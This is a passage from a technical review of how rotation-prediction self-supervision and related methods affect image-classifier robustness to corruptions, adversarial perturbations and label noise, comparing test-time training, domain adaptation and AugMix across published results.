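| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.2 | 91.9 | +3.7 |
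| COCO | Caltech | 92.6 | 90.7 | −1.9 |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.4 | 89.3 | +2.9 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.8 | 91.0 | +3.2 |
| MNIST digits | SVHN | 23.1 | 24.8 | +1.8 |
| MNIST digits | USPS | 65.5 | 53.1 | −12.4 |

The estimates can distinguish a classifier that works from one that has failed, as on SVHN, but they are less useful for small changes. The CIFAR-10 network was 94.8% accurate on the original test set. Its accuracy fell 6.6 points on CIFAR-10.1, and the estimate captured less than half of that drop. The true accuracies on the three COCO collections differ by only six points, and the method wrongly ranks ImageNet first instead of Caltech.

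Deng and colleagues also tried estimating accuracy with simpler rules, such as counting an image as correct whenever the classifier's top probability is above 0.9. On CIFAR-10.1, three of the four simple rules had smaller errors than the rotation method. On the COCO collections, the best simple rule had a typical error of 0.4 points, compared with 2.7 for rotation. On the digits, the rotation method did best, with an error of 8.9 points compared with at least 16.7 for the simple rules.

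They point out that the simple rules depend heavily on the threshold, which nobody can choose without labels. But the line also needs labels, so the comparison is not quite fair. The line becomes stable only after fitting to about 200 altered test sets. Someone could use the same sets to choose a threshold, which might improve the simple rules' results.

Rotation is not essential either. With a jigsaw task, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was still above 0.95, but adding that task lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by about two points. Deng and colleagues note that the method would fail on objects such as balls, and that images from unknown classes could distort the estimate.

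### Should a detector flag a foggy ship?

If rotation accuracy falls whenever corruption makes classification harder, the anomaly score should rise on corrupted images of familiar objects. The rotation head would then be useful for warning of bad conditions but less reliable for detecting new kinds of object. Robustness training is meant to help the system classify a foggy ship correctly, but a detector that flags the image may prevent the system from answering.

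Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should ignore changes such as compression damage and respond only to changes in what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the familiar images in their ImageNet-1K test. For the maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. Most of the detectors lost more than 10 points on near outliers, evidently because they were responding to the damage as well as to the objects.

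Flagging a damaged image is sometimes the right choice, though. In the ImageNet-C tests described earlier, networks classified only 1% to 3% of the noisiest photographs correctly, so refusing to answer loses almost no correct answers. It loses more when the damage is moderate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70 of 100 images of ships in fog, and a detector flags 40 of the images, including 25 that the classifier got right. Accuracy on the remaining 60 rises to 75%, but the system discards 25 correct answers to avoid 15 wrong ones.

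Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful an error would be and how likely the classifier is to be wrong about the image. Calibrated confidence estimates that likelihood, but an anomaly score that rises for both fog and novelty does not, so a system that has to handle both would do better to keep confidence and the anomaly score separate. Researchers could measure how badly the rotation score confuses corruption with novelty by testing whether it ranks CIFAR-100 images as more anomalous than corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at each severity, with and without the rotation term.

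## Adversarial attacks and wrong labels

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported gains against adversarial attacks and wrong labels, but both required more than plain joint training. For attacks, they added rotation prediction to a defence that already worked. For wrong labels, they first trained the network on rotation prediction alone.

### Rotation prediction inside adversarial training

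In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered to make it fail. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change within this limit. It starts from a random change and takes ten small steps meant to raise the network's loss. After each step, it cuts any change larger than 8 back to 8.

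With the rotation loss added, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p(y \mid x')\big) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\mathrm{CE}\big(r,\,p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x'))\big)\Big], \qquad x' = \mathrm{PGD}(x),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and λ is 0.5. Both heads therefore learn from the altered image x′ instead of the original x. During training PGD tries to raise both losses, but the test attack targets only the object's class. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

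| Training | Clean images | Under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial, with rotation prediction | 83.5 | 50.4 |

Rotation prediction raised accuracy under attack by 5.6 points and lowered it on clean images by 0.7 points. The gain grew with the size of the perturbation the attacker could use. Lengthening the attack from 20 steps to 100 did not change the results. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, because some defences only make gradients hard to follow and leave the network as easy to fool as before. SPSA did not lower accuracy any more than the gradient-based attack did.

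They report no attack on a network trained with rotation prediction but without adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show that the auxiliary task protects an ordinarily trained network. Related work gives little reason to expect much protection. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found that two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and EMP-SSL, were vulnerable to attack unless combined with adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised models with one supervised model. The self-supervised models generally resisted attacks better on ImageNet, but the gap narrowed considerably after fine-tuning. Both papers study pre-training, so they are indirect evidence about joint training.

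### The smaller gain over TRADES

TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, applies the classification loss to the clean image and also penalizes any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and altered images. Adding rotation prediction to TRADES raised accuracy under attack by only 1.22 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that combining TRADES with rotation prediction scored 7.79 points above standard adversarial training. If they mean the 44.8% baseline, TRADES alone reached about 51.4%, and rotation prediction raised this to 52.6%. On that reading, switching to TRADES added about 6.6 points, more than adding rotation prediction did. Rotation prediction also added only about a fifth as much to TRADES as it did to standard adversarial training.

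Anyone who needs protection from attackers would start with a strong defence, so the 1.22-point gain is a better guide than the 5.6-point gain to how much the rotation task would help them. The smaller gain also suggests that TRADES and rotation prediction partly correct the same weakness. A gain of 1.22 points is small enough that it needs checking with repeated training runs, which the paper does not report.

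### A retest with AutoAttack

PGD can overestimate a network's robustness by missing changes that would fool it. Researchers now often use AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) used AutoAttack to test many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, including one with rotation prediction.

Their main subject was robust overfitting. Partway through adversarial training, robustness on test images often starts to fall while robustness on training images keeps rising. A simple remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out images under attack. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18. The rotation row uses the best of five weights for the rotation loss. The last row is a simple comparison in which 30% of the training images in each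 batch received random labels.

| Training | Clean, no early stopping | AutoAttack, no early stopping | AutoAttack, early stopping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 37.2 | 45.4 |
| With rotation prediction | 82.9 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| TRADES | 78.3 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| With random labels | 80.1 | 43.8 | 44.5 |

Without early stopping, rotation prediction gained 5.7 points, almost exactly the gain from 2019. With early stopping, it did 2.2 points worse than plain adversarial training. The other four weights did worse still, by up to 4.0 points.

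Early stopping removed the gain, not the stronger attack, since under PGD rotation prediction also helped by 5.7 points without early stopping and hurt by 3.0 with it. The benefit seems to have come from preventing overfitting, which early stopping does with less computation. Without early stopping, the plain network correctly classified 89.3% of the attacked training images, compared with 55.0% for the network with rotations, so the auxiliary task did reduce how closely the network fit the training set. Random labels, which carry no information about shape or orientation, had a similar effect and gave slightly more robustness than rotation prediction.

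Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe using early stopping for their 2019 networks. If their baseline overfitted, much of the 5.6-point gain from rotations could have come from reducing that overfitting. Rotations would then have had less to improve when combined with TRADES, which also reduces overfitting.

Stutz and colleagues used only 1,000 test images in their retest, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the 2.2-point loss could be due to chance. They also used half of each batch for classification and half for rotation, so the classifier saw half as many labelled images per step as the plain network. Each rotated image appeared at one random angle instead of all four. A fairer test would keep the 2019 procedure and add early stopping to both networks.

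### What the training attack targets

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the gain was similar when the training attack ignored the rotation loss, and concluded that the rotation loss itself was crucial. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained several versions of a ResNet-18 at 8/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD. Accuracy is again in percent.

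| Auxiliary task and training attack | Clean | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No auxiliary task | 85.5 | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| Rotation, on unattacked copies | 86.6 | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Rotation, attack on class loss only | 86.2 | 45.8 | 35.5 |
| Rotation, attack on both losses | 84.6 | 48.1 | 38.8 |
| Jigsaw, attack on both losses | 83.9 | 47.6 | 37.7 |

Rotation prediction added 3.4 points at 8/255 when the attack targeted both losses, and about one point or less otherwise. Kucer and colleagues compare training with attacks on both losses to training against several attackers at once, because the network has to resist changes aimed at two different tasks. The jigsaw task worked nearly as well, which they take as evidence that the benefit is not specific to rotation.

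When they gave both heads the same rotated images, accuracy fell to 74.9% on clean images and 36.6% under attack. As in the 2019 control with rotation augmentation, making the classifier handle rotated objects hurt performance.

These experiments can't settle the question of overfitting. Kucer and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest clean accuracy on held-out images, not the most robust version, so their baseline may have been trained past the point where it was most robust.

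Using several self-supervised tasks instead of one may add little extra protection against attacks. *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (2022) applied self-supervision at test time to try to reverse an attack on an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under PGD rose from 63.9% to 65.3% with one task and to 65.6% with several. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89.7% to 86.6% with one task and to 87.7% with several.

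### Training on wrong labels

For the last of the 2019 tests, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately replaced some of the training labels. A corruption matrix C gives the probability that an image of class i receives label j:

$$C = (1-s)\,I + \frac{s}{K}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

I is the identity matrix, K is the number of classes, and every entry of 11ᵀ is 1. In effect, the program replaces a fraction s of the labels with random ones, some of which are correct by chance. With ten classes and s = 0.6, an image keeps its correct label with probability 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and gets each wrong label with probability 0.06.

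The network was trained in the two stages mentioned earlier, with 100 passes through the data on rotations alone and then 40 on both losses, so only the second stage was joint training. The table shows the average error in percent over eleven values of s, from 0 to 1. It also includes Gold Loss Correction (GLC), a method that uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate C and correct for it.

| Dataset | Trusted labels used by GLC | Ordinary training | With rotations |
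|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | None (no GLC) | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | None (no GLC) | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 48.3 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 39.1 | 36.8 |

Without trusted labels, rotation prediction lowered the average error by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100. These averages understate the gain where improvement is possible, because they include s = 1. The labels there are pure noise, so a network without trusted labels should get about 90% of CIFAR-10 wrong whatever else it learns. Excluding that setting, the average CIFAR-10 error would be roughly 21% without rotation prediction and 15% with it.

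Rotations also helped GLC in every case. On CIFAR-10, adding them to GLC with 5% trusted labels gave a lower error than doubling the trusted labels (10.5% compared with 11.6%), but on CIFAR-100, doubling the trusted labels worked better.

Rotation prediction is a plausible remedy here because its labels are always right, even when the class labels are wrong. But the short second stage may explain part of the improvement. A network that trains for long on wrong labels starts to memorise them, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a longer second stage leads to this kind of overfitting. Their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning rotations from that of training for less time on wrong labels. Comparisons with an ordinary network trained for fewer passes, or with a network pre-trained on rotations and then fine-tuned on class labels alone, would help separate the two.

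The recipe increases error when the labels are correct, so there is no reason to use this version on a carefully labelled dataset. At s = 0, the error was 1.3 points higher than with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. A longer second stage can remove this increase, but it also makes the model memorise more wrong labels if there are any. Above s = 0.2, the level at which about 18% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, rotations helped in every comparison.

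### Robust to attacks but not to fog

Neither gain is evidence that a network will be robust to common corruptions. The wrong-label tests used uncorrupted images, and the attacks changed each colour value by only a few levels. An adversarially trained network can do very badly on corruptions that look mild to a person.

Sun and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10-C that was trained with adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that pushes the network to give an image and its attacked version similar raw class scores. It was trained without the rotation task. The table shows its percentage error at severity 5, alongside the errors of the group-normalised networks from the earlier retest.

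| Test images | Ordinary training | Joint training with rotation | Adversarial logit pairing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 8.9 | 8.1 | 16.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.5 | 49.4 | 22.7 |
| Pixelation | 55.8 | 51.6 | 20.2 |
| Brightness | 13.5 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| Fog | 28.1 | 27.5 | 64.8 |
| Contrast | 25.0 | 25.3 | 73.6 |
| Average of all fifteen | 34.6 | 33.3 | 30.0 |

Adversarial logit pairing more than halved the error on Gaussian noise but more than doubled it on fog and nearly tripled it on low-contrast images. Its average error was still the lowest of the three, so the average alone doesn't show these failures. The advantage depends on severity. At severity 2, its average error was higher than that of ordinary training (19.7% compared with 18.8%), and so was its error on low-contrast images (29.2% compared with 10.0%).

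A likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences between pixels. This helps with noise, which adds such differences. But fog and low contrast shrink the differences that separate an object from its background, so the network may fail to detect them. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Even within adversarial training, the version of rotation prediction that helped most against strong attacks lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Kucer and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-C, using networks trained against attacks that limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Accuracy averaged 78.4% without rotation prediction. Adding it raised accuracy to 80.2% when the network predicted rotations of unattacked copies, and to 79.2% when the training attack targeted only the class loss. Accuracy fell to 76.5%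 when the attack targeted both losses, the version that had helped most against strong attacks.

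## What unlabelled corrupted images add

In the main corruption tests so far, the network learned to predict rotations only from clean training images. Adding unlabelled foggy or noisy target images to the same task shows how much of the benefit comes from the task and how much from seeing the corruption.

### Adding target images to training

With rotation as the only auxiliary task, the domain adaptation method of Sun, Tzeng and colleagues minimises

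$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S} l_m(x,y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in S} l_s(x) \;+\; \sum_{x\in T} l_s(x),$$

where S is the labelled source set, T is the unlabelled target set, and l_m and l_s are the classification and rotation losses. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program draws a batch made up of half source and half target images, ignores the source labels, rotates the images, and updates the encoder and the rotation head.
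2. It draws a batch of labelled source images and updates the encoder and the class head.

The even split stops the larger set from dominating the rotation task.

Without target labels, nobody can measure accuracy on the target to decide when to stop training. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues instead track two numbers after each pass t through the data. D is the distance between the average features of the source and target images, and e is the classification error on source images, both measured on images held out from training. They keep the version of the network with the lowest value of

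$$u_t = \frac{D_t}{\min D} + \frac{e_t}{\min e}.$$

They call this a rule of thumb with no statistical guarantee. They don't use D as a training loss, because a network has enough parameters to make the two averages match without learning anything useful.

### Updating the network on test images

Test-time training starts from a jointly trained network. As described earlier, the standard procedure of Sun, Wang and colleagues takes ten steps on the rotation loss for each test image, classifies the image, and then restores the original encoder. Each step uses a fresh batch of altered copies and the learning rate from the end of training (0.001). The online version takes one step per image and keeps the result, so the encoder for each image starts from the one left by the image before:

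$$\theta_e^{(t)} = \theta_e^{(t-1)} - \eta\,\nabla l_s\big(x_t;\,\theta_s,\,\theta_e^{(t-1)}\big).$$

Here η is the learning rate, and θ_e and θ_s are the parameters of the encoder and the rotation head. The class head never changes, so the method helps only when encoder changes that improve rotation prediction also improve classification. This is the gradient condition discussed earlier.

### The same task with different images

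Sun, Wang and colleagues tested all these options on CIFAR-10-C. They report the error for each corruption separately. The severity-5 averages below are arithmetic means of the fifteen values, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Images used for rotation prediction | Clean error | Severity-5 error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | None | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| Source-only joint training | Clean training images | 8.1 | 33.3 |
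| Single-image updates, then reset | Training images, then the image to classify | 7.9 | 31.0 |
| Domain adaptation | Training images and the whole unlabelled test set | 9.0 | 22.6 |
| Updates carried along a stream | Training images, then each test image as it arrives | 8.2 | 20.4 |

Error is 14.2 points lower with stream updates than with ordinary training. Joint training on source data alone accounts for 1.3 points, single-image updates for another 2.3, and carrying updates forward from one image to the next for the remaining 10.6. In this setup, about three quarters of the benefit therefore comes from learning from many images with the same corruption.

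The pattern on ImageNet-C is similar. Average accuracy at severity 5 was 13.4% with ordinary training, 14.4% with source-only joint training, 16.4% with single-image updates and 33.7% with stream updates. For most corruptions, accuracy was still rising near the end of the 50,000 images. Frosted-glass blur was an exception, with accuracy below 7% for every method.

Source-only training looks better on mild corruption. At severity 1 on CIFAR-10-C, the same four methods have average errors of 15.5%, 14.6%, 14.0% and 11.9%. Joint training alone provides about a quarter of the total gain, though that gain is much smaller than at higher severity.

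Domain adaptation did worse than stream updates on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although it had the whole test set in advance. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, while a network updated along a stream can forget the clean images. The two methods also train differently, so the comparison doesn't establish that this explains the gap.

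The large gain from stream updates may depend on the streams being uniform, since each contained one corruption at one severity. On the more varied video frames of VID-Robust, accuracy rose only from 63.5% with source-only joint training to 63.8% with single-image updates and 64.3% with stream updates. But that test has just 1,109 frames, so the stream may also have been too short to help much.

### Is the rotation task necessary?

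Every method in the table that uses target images also uses rotation prediction, so the table cannot show whether the network needs rotation prediction to benefit from those images. A different experiment suggests that it may not. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) adapted an ordinary Wide ResNet with batch normalisation, using 200 CIFAR-10-C images at a time.

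The simplest method tested replaces the normalisation statistics stored during training with those of the current test batch. It has no auxiliary task and makes no gradient updates, yet it raised accuracy at severity 5 from 56.5% to 79.6%. TENT, which also adjusts the scale and shift of each normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident, reached 81.4%.

An accuracy of 79.6% is an error of 20.4%, the same as for rotation updates along a stream. The match is a coincidence because the networks differ, but the result shows that unlabelled images can be very useful without a rotation task. Some of the gain probably comes from correcting a weakness specific to batch normalisation, since the ordinary network with group normalisation in the earlier table started with a much lower error, 34.6% compared with 43.5%.

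Normalisation also affects rotation updates. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' experiments with batch normalisation, single-image updates lowered average error at severity 5 from 46.6% to 35.9%, but the ordinary group-normalised network had a lower error without any updates. The stream version did not work with batch normalisation, because unreliable batch statistics become a bigger problem over thousands of updates.

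### When target images are no help

Test-time training is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues estimate that it makes classification slower by a factor of

$$2 \times \text{batch size} \times \text{number of updates}.$$

With 32 copies per batch, for example, ten updates would make it 640 times slower, and the stream version's single update would make it 64 times slower. They suggest skipping images with a low rotation loss, about 80% of the total, or replacing the ten updates with a single larger one. Both worked well in early trials, but they had not tested either thoroughly.

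Stream updates also depend on each image resembling the ones before it, though the corruption can change gradually. When Sun, Wang and colleagues slowly increased the noise from severity 1 to 5, stream updates still did better than both source-only training and single-image updates. But Bartler and colleagues argue that in practice, a different corruption on each image may be more likely than one lasting change. This could plausibly happen in a service that receives photographs from thousands of unrelated phones. Single-image updates would suit such a service better, but they gained only 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and require more computation.

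Domain adaptation adds no computation when the network is in use, but it needs target images in advance and new training for each new set of conditions.

Stream updates are a problem if someone has to approve a model before deployment, because they keep changing the model afterwards. Single-image updates start from the same weights for every image, so a tester can evaluate the whole procedure in advance.

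Source-only training remains an option when there are no target images before deployment and updates are ruled out, either because the device has too little computing power or because its owner does not allow them. In that case, the relevant gain in the table is the 1.3 points from source-only joint training.

### Long and changing streams

Most newer methods in recent comparisons do not use rotation prediction. Many start from an ordinary classifier and train it on its own predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the updates can reinforce the errors until the network assigns nearly every image to a few classes, a failure researchers call model collapse.

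Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested for collapse on Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark of long streams in which one corruption gradually replaces another. On its easiest level, an unadapted ResNet-50 averaged 33.9% accuracy. ROID, which keeps blending the original weights back into the network, reached 49.9%. But four other methods did worse than no adaptation, including PALM, a 2025 method, at 1.6%. On the hardest level, the unadapted network averaged 1.3%, and seven of the 13 existing methods and combinations in the main comparison scored lower.

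Restoring the original weights at regular intervals raised the accuracy of one method, ETA, from 19.0% to 39.4% on the middle level. Lim and colleagues instead reset the network when its predictions concentrate on too few classes, and they restore only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. This raised ETA's accuracy to 41.9% on the middle level and 17.1% on the hardest level, where regular resets gave 9.8%.

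Collapse can also be easy to miss in a short test. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied methods in which a network, the student, learns from the outputs of a second copy, the teacher. After each batch, the usual method updates the teacher's weights by

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}, \qquad \beta = 0.999.$$

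This makes the teacher change slowly, but the direct contribution of its original weights shrinks to βⁿ after n updates. That is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000, so the student's errors eventually affect the teacher. Setting β to 1 keeps the teacher fixed.

The table shows the student's average accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, after 1 and 20 passes through the corruptions, and on CCC. The consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's class predictions. The contrastive loss compares features and uses no class predictions.

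| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | Running average | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Running average | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

Both kinds of teacher seem to work after one pass, but over longer streams the averaged teacher can leave the student worse than a network that never adapted.

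The contrastive results suggest that rotation updates could also lead to collapse, even though rotation labels are always correct. The contrastive loss doesn't depend on guessed classes either, yet a network adapted with it and an averaged teacher became far less accurate on CCC than the unadapted network. Updates to the encoder can apparently make its features unsuitable for the class head even when no wrong class label is involved. The rotation experiments of Sun, Wang and colleagues used streams of at most 50,000 images with one type of corruption each, so they don't show what would happen on a stream like CCC.

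Other tests found less damage. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) replayed streams of mixed corruptions two and three times. It reports that a competing method, DeYO, lost 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 5% on CIFAR-100-C, while its own method stayed nearly stable. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions, but their test was much shorter than some of Lim and colleagues' streams, which ran for 110,000 batches.

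Adaptation can also slightly reduce accuracy when there is little to correct. Each of the three methods that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. At severity 1, the affected corruptions were brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur. Rotation updates along a stream did worse than source-only joint training on the same four corruptions, and no others, at that severity, by at most 0.3 points.

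### Does test-time adaptation still need joint training?

Joint training prepares a network for rotation updates by making both heads depend on the same features. According to *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, if the last stage of training instead uses only class labels, the encoder specialises in features for classification, and self-supervised updates at test time can then destroy features that the class head needs.

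That paper therefore starts from the frozen-encoder network described earlier instead of a jointly trained one. For each test image, it updates the encoder for 20 steps on the reconstruction task, then resets the encoder. Average accuracy at severity 5 on ImageNet-C rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. This 11.2-point gain is much larger than the 2.0 points from single-image rotation updates on the same benchmark, although the network is also far larger. A single image can therefore help more than the rotation results suggest, but the encoder still needs self-supervised training beforehand.

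D'Innocente and colleagues keep the main encoder fixed at test time and update only the separate block that learned to solve jigsaws. The updates therefore don't change the main features, but the block still has to learn its task alongside the classifier during training.

TENT and many other recent methods need neither kind of preparation and can adapt an ordinary pre-trained classifier at test time. Joint training might still give these methods a better starting point. Running TENT on two networks that differ only in whether they learned to predict rotations would test this.

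## Data augmentation and large-scale pre-training compared

Data augmentation and large-scale pre-training are two other defences that need no target images. In large-scale pre-training, a network learns general features from a bigger collection of images, often without labels, before it learns the main task. Augmentation is fairly easy to compare with rotation prediction because both have been tested with the same network on nearly the same benchmark. Pre-training is harder to compare because so much else changes with it.

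### AugMix step by step

The best-documented augmentation defence against corruption comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. Dan Hendrycks was the first author of both this paper and the 2019 rotation paper. AugMix prepares each training photograph as follows:

1. The program randomly mirrors and crops the photograph, as in ordinary training.
2. It makes three altered versions. For each one it picks one to three simple operations at random, such as turning the image by a few degrees, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another.
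3. It averages the three versions, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. It blends this average with the original photograph, using another random weight.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to make a second mixture.

For an image x, each mixture is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x),$$

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three chains of operations, the w's are the weights in step 3, and m is the weight in step 4. By default, m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the original contributes half of the mixture on average. A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Blending several short chains with the original gives varied images that still show the object.

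The network then predicts the class of the original and of both mixtures. Training minimises

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big), \qquad M = \frac{p + p_1 + p_2}{3}.$$

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the three images, and M is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. The second term, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalises disagreement among the three predictions, and λ sets its weight.

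Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the original but 0.7 and 0.5 for the mixtures. The average is 0.7, and the three divergences from it are 0.116, 0 and 0.087. Their mean is 0.068, which is the second term before weighting. It would be zero if all three probabilities were 0.9. The network could also remove the disagreement by becoming less sure about the original, but that would raise the first term.

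Like rotation prediction, AugMix compares only the prediction for the original photograph with the human label, and uses the altered copies in a second loss that needs no label. But AugMix's second loss trains the network to give the same answer for every copy, while rotation prediction trains it to tell the copies apart.

### Results on the same network

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested AugMix and several other training methods on the 40-2 Wide ResNet, the same network used in the 2019 rotation experiment. The table shows the average error on CIFAR-10-C, in percent. The rotation figures are averages over nineteen corruptions, and the others are averages over fifteen.

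| Method | Ordinary training | With the method | Reduction (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotation prediction | 27.7 | 23.1 | 4.6 |
| Cutout | 26.9 | 26.8 | 0.1 |
| CutMix | 26.9 | 27.1 | −0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 26.9 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| AutoAugment | 26.9 | 23.9 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 26.9 | 22.3 | 4.6 |
| AugMix | 26.9 | 11.2 | 15.7 |

AugMix removed 58% of the errors, compared with 17% for rotation prediction. The ordinary networks they were compared with had similar errors, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the difference. Some of AugMix's advantage comes from its training images resembling the test corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues found that it still lowered the error by 11.1 points on the less similar corruptions of CIFAR-10-C-bar.

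Rotation prediction did about as well as Mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs and their labels. Mixup passes each blended image through the network once, while AugMix passes three copies of each photograph and rotation prediction passes four, so rotation prediction takes the most computation to train.

AugMix also lowered the same network's error on CIFAR-100-C, from 53.3% to 35.9%, whereas the unpublished result for rotation prediction was a gain of only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix improved results for every corruption at every severity. Rotation prediction was nearly as consistent in 2019, with a small loss only on JPEG compression, but the later retests were more mixed.

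Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also measured calibration, which the rotation paper did not. They report that AugMix reduced calibration error on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Their measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count more than they do in the expected calibration error. AugMix also lowered a measure of how often predictions changed between neighbouring frames, from 57.2% to 37.4%, on ImageNet sequences that change gradually, such as a picture becoming brighter.

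Later augmentation methods have improved on AugMix, but by much less than AugMix improved on ordinary training. *NoisyMix* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix averaged 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over five runs (range 88.1% to 89.3%). It lists 90.36% for AugMax, a later variant. The NoisyMix method beat AugMix by more than 5% on CIFAR-100-C. It injects noise during training, so part of that gain may come from the benchmark's three noise corruptions.

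### Would the gains add?

A network could be trained on AugMix images and to predict rotations at the same time. The comparison above doesn't include such a network, so it doesn't show whether the gains from the two methods would add up.

The gains from rotation prediction and AugMix are unlikely to add in full on CIFAR-10-C. Subtracting rotation prediction's 4.6-point gain from AugMix's 11.2% error would leave 6.6%, only slightly above the ordinary 2019 network's 5.3% error on clean images. If rotation prediction instead removed the same proportion of errors as before, 17%, the error would fall by 1.9 points to 9.3%. Even that may be optimistic, because in the image-style experiments on PACS, rotation prediction's gain disappeared once style transfer had made the training images more varied.

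The two losses could also conflict, because AugMix turns some images by a few degrees and trains the model to make the same prediction. The conflict is probably mild, since the rotation head only has to recognise quarter turns, and AugMix's second loss applies to the class probabilities, not directly to the features that the rotation head uses.

A method from 2026 shows that AugMix does leave room for another training method, at least on ImageNet-C. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, replace some of a network's first-layer filters early in training. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to a pattern such as an edge. To judge how stable a filter is, they compare its output z for a clean image x with its output ẑ for a corrupted copy x̂:

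$$D = \frac{\lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert}{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert}.$$

A low value means the output changed little relative to the damage to the image. A trained ResNet-18 lost less accuracy under corruption when it kept the more stable half of its first-layer filters than when it kept the less stable half. In each case, the other half was switched off and a new linear classifier was trained on clean images.

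Their training method uses this finding to score the current set of filters at intervals during early training. A set scores higher if its outputs are similar for clean and corrupted images, and later sets get a bonus because filters become better at distinguishing objects as training continues. The program then takes the best set, keeps the more stable half, and replaces the other half with copies of the stable filters, altered by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing their grids of weights. Ordinary training then continues. Scoring the filters takes about a third of a second, compared with 38 minutes for one pass through the training data, and the finished network is no slower to run.

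The next table gives results for a ResNet-50. The last three columns are mCEs in percent. The 3D column uses Kar and colleagues' corruptions, which are based on scene geometry.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
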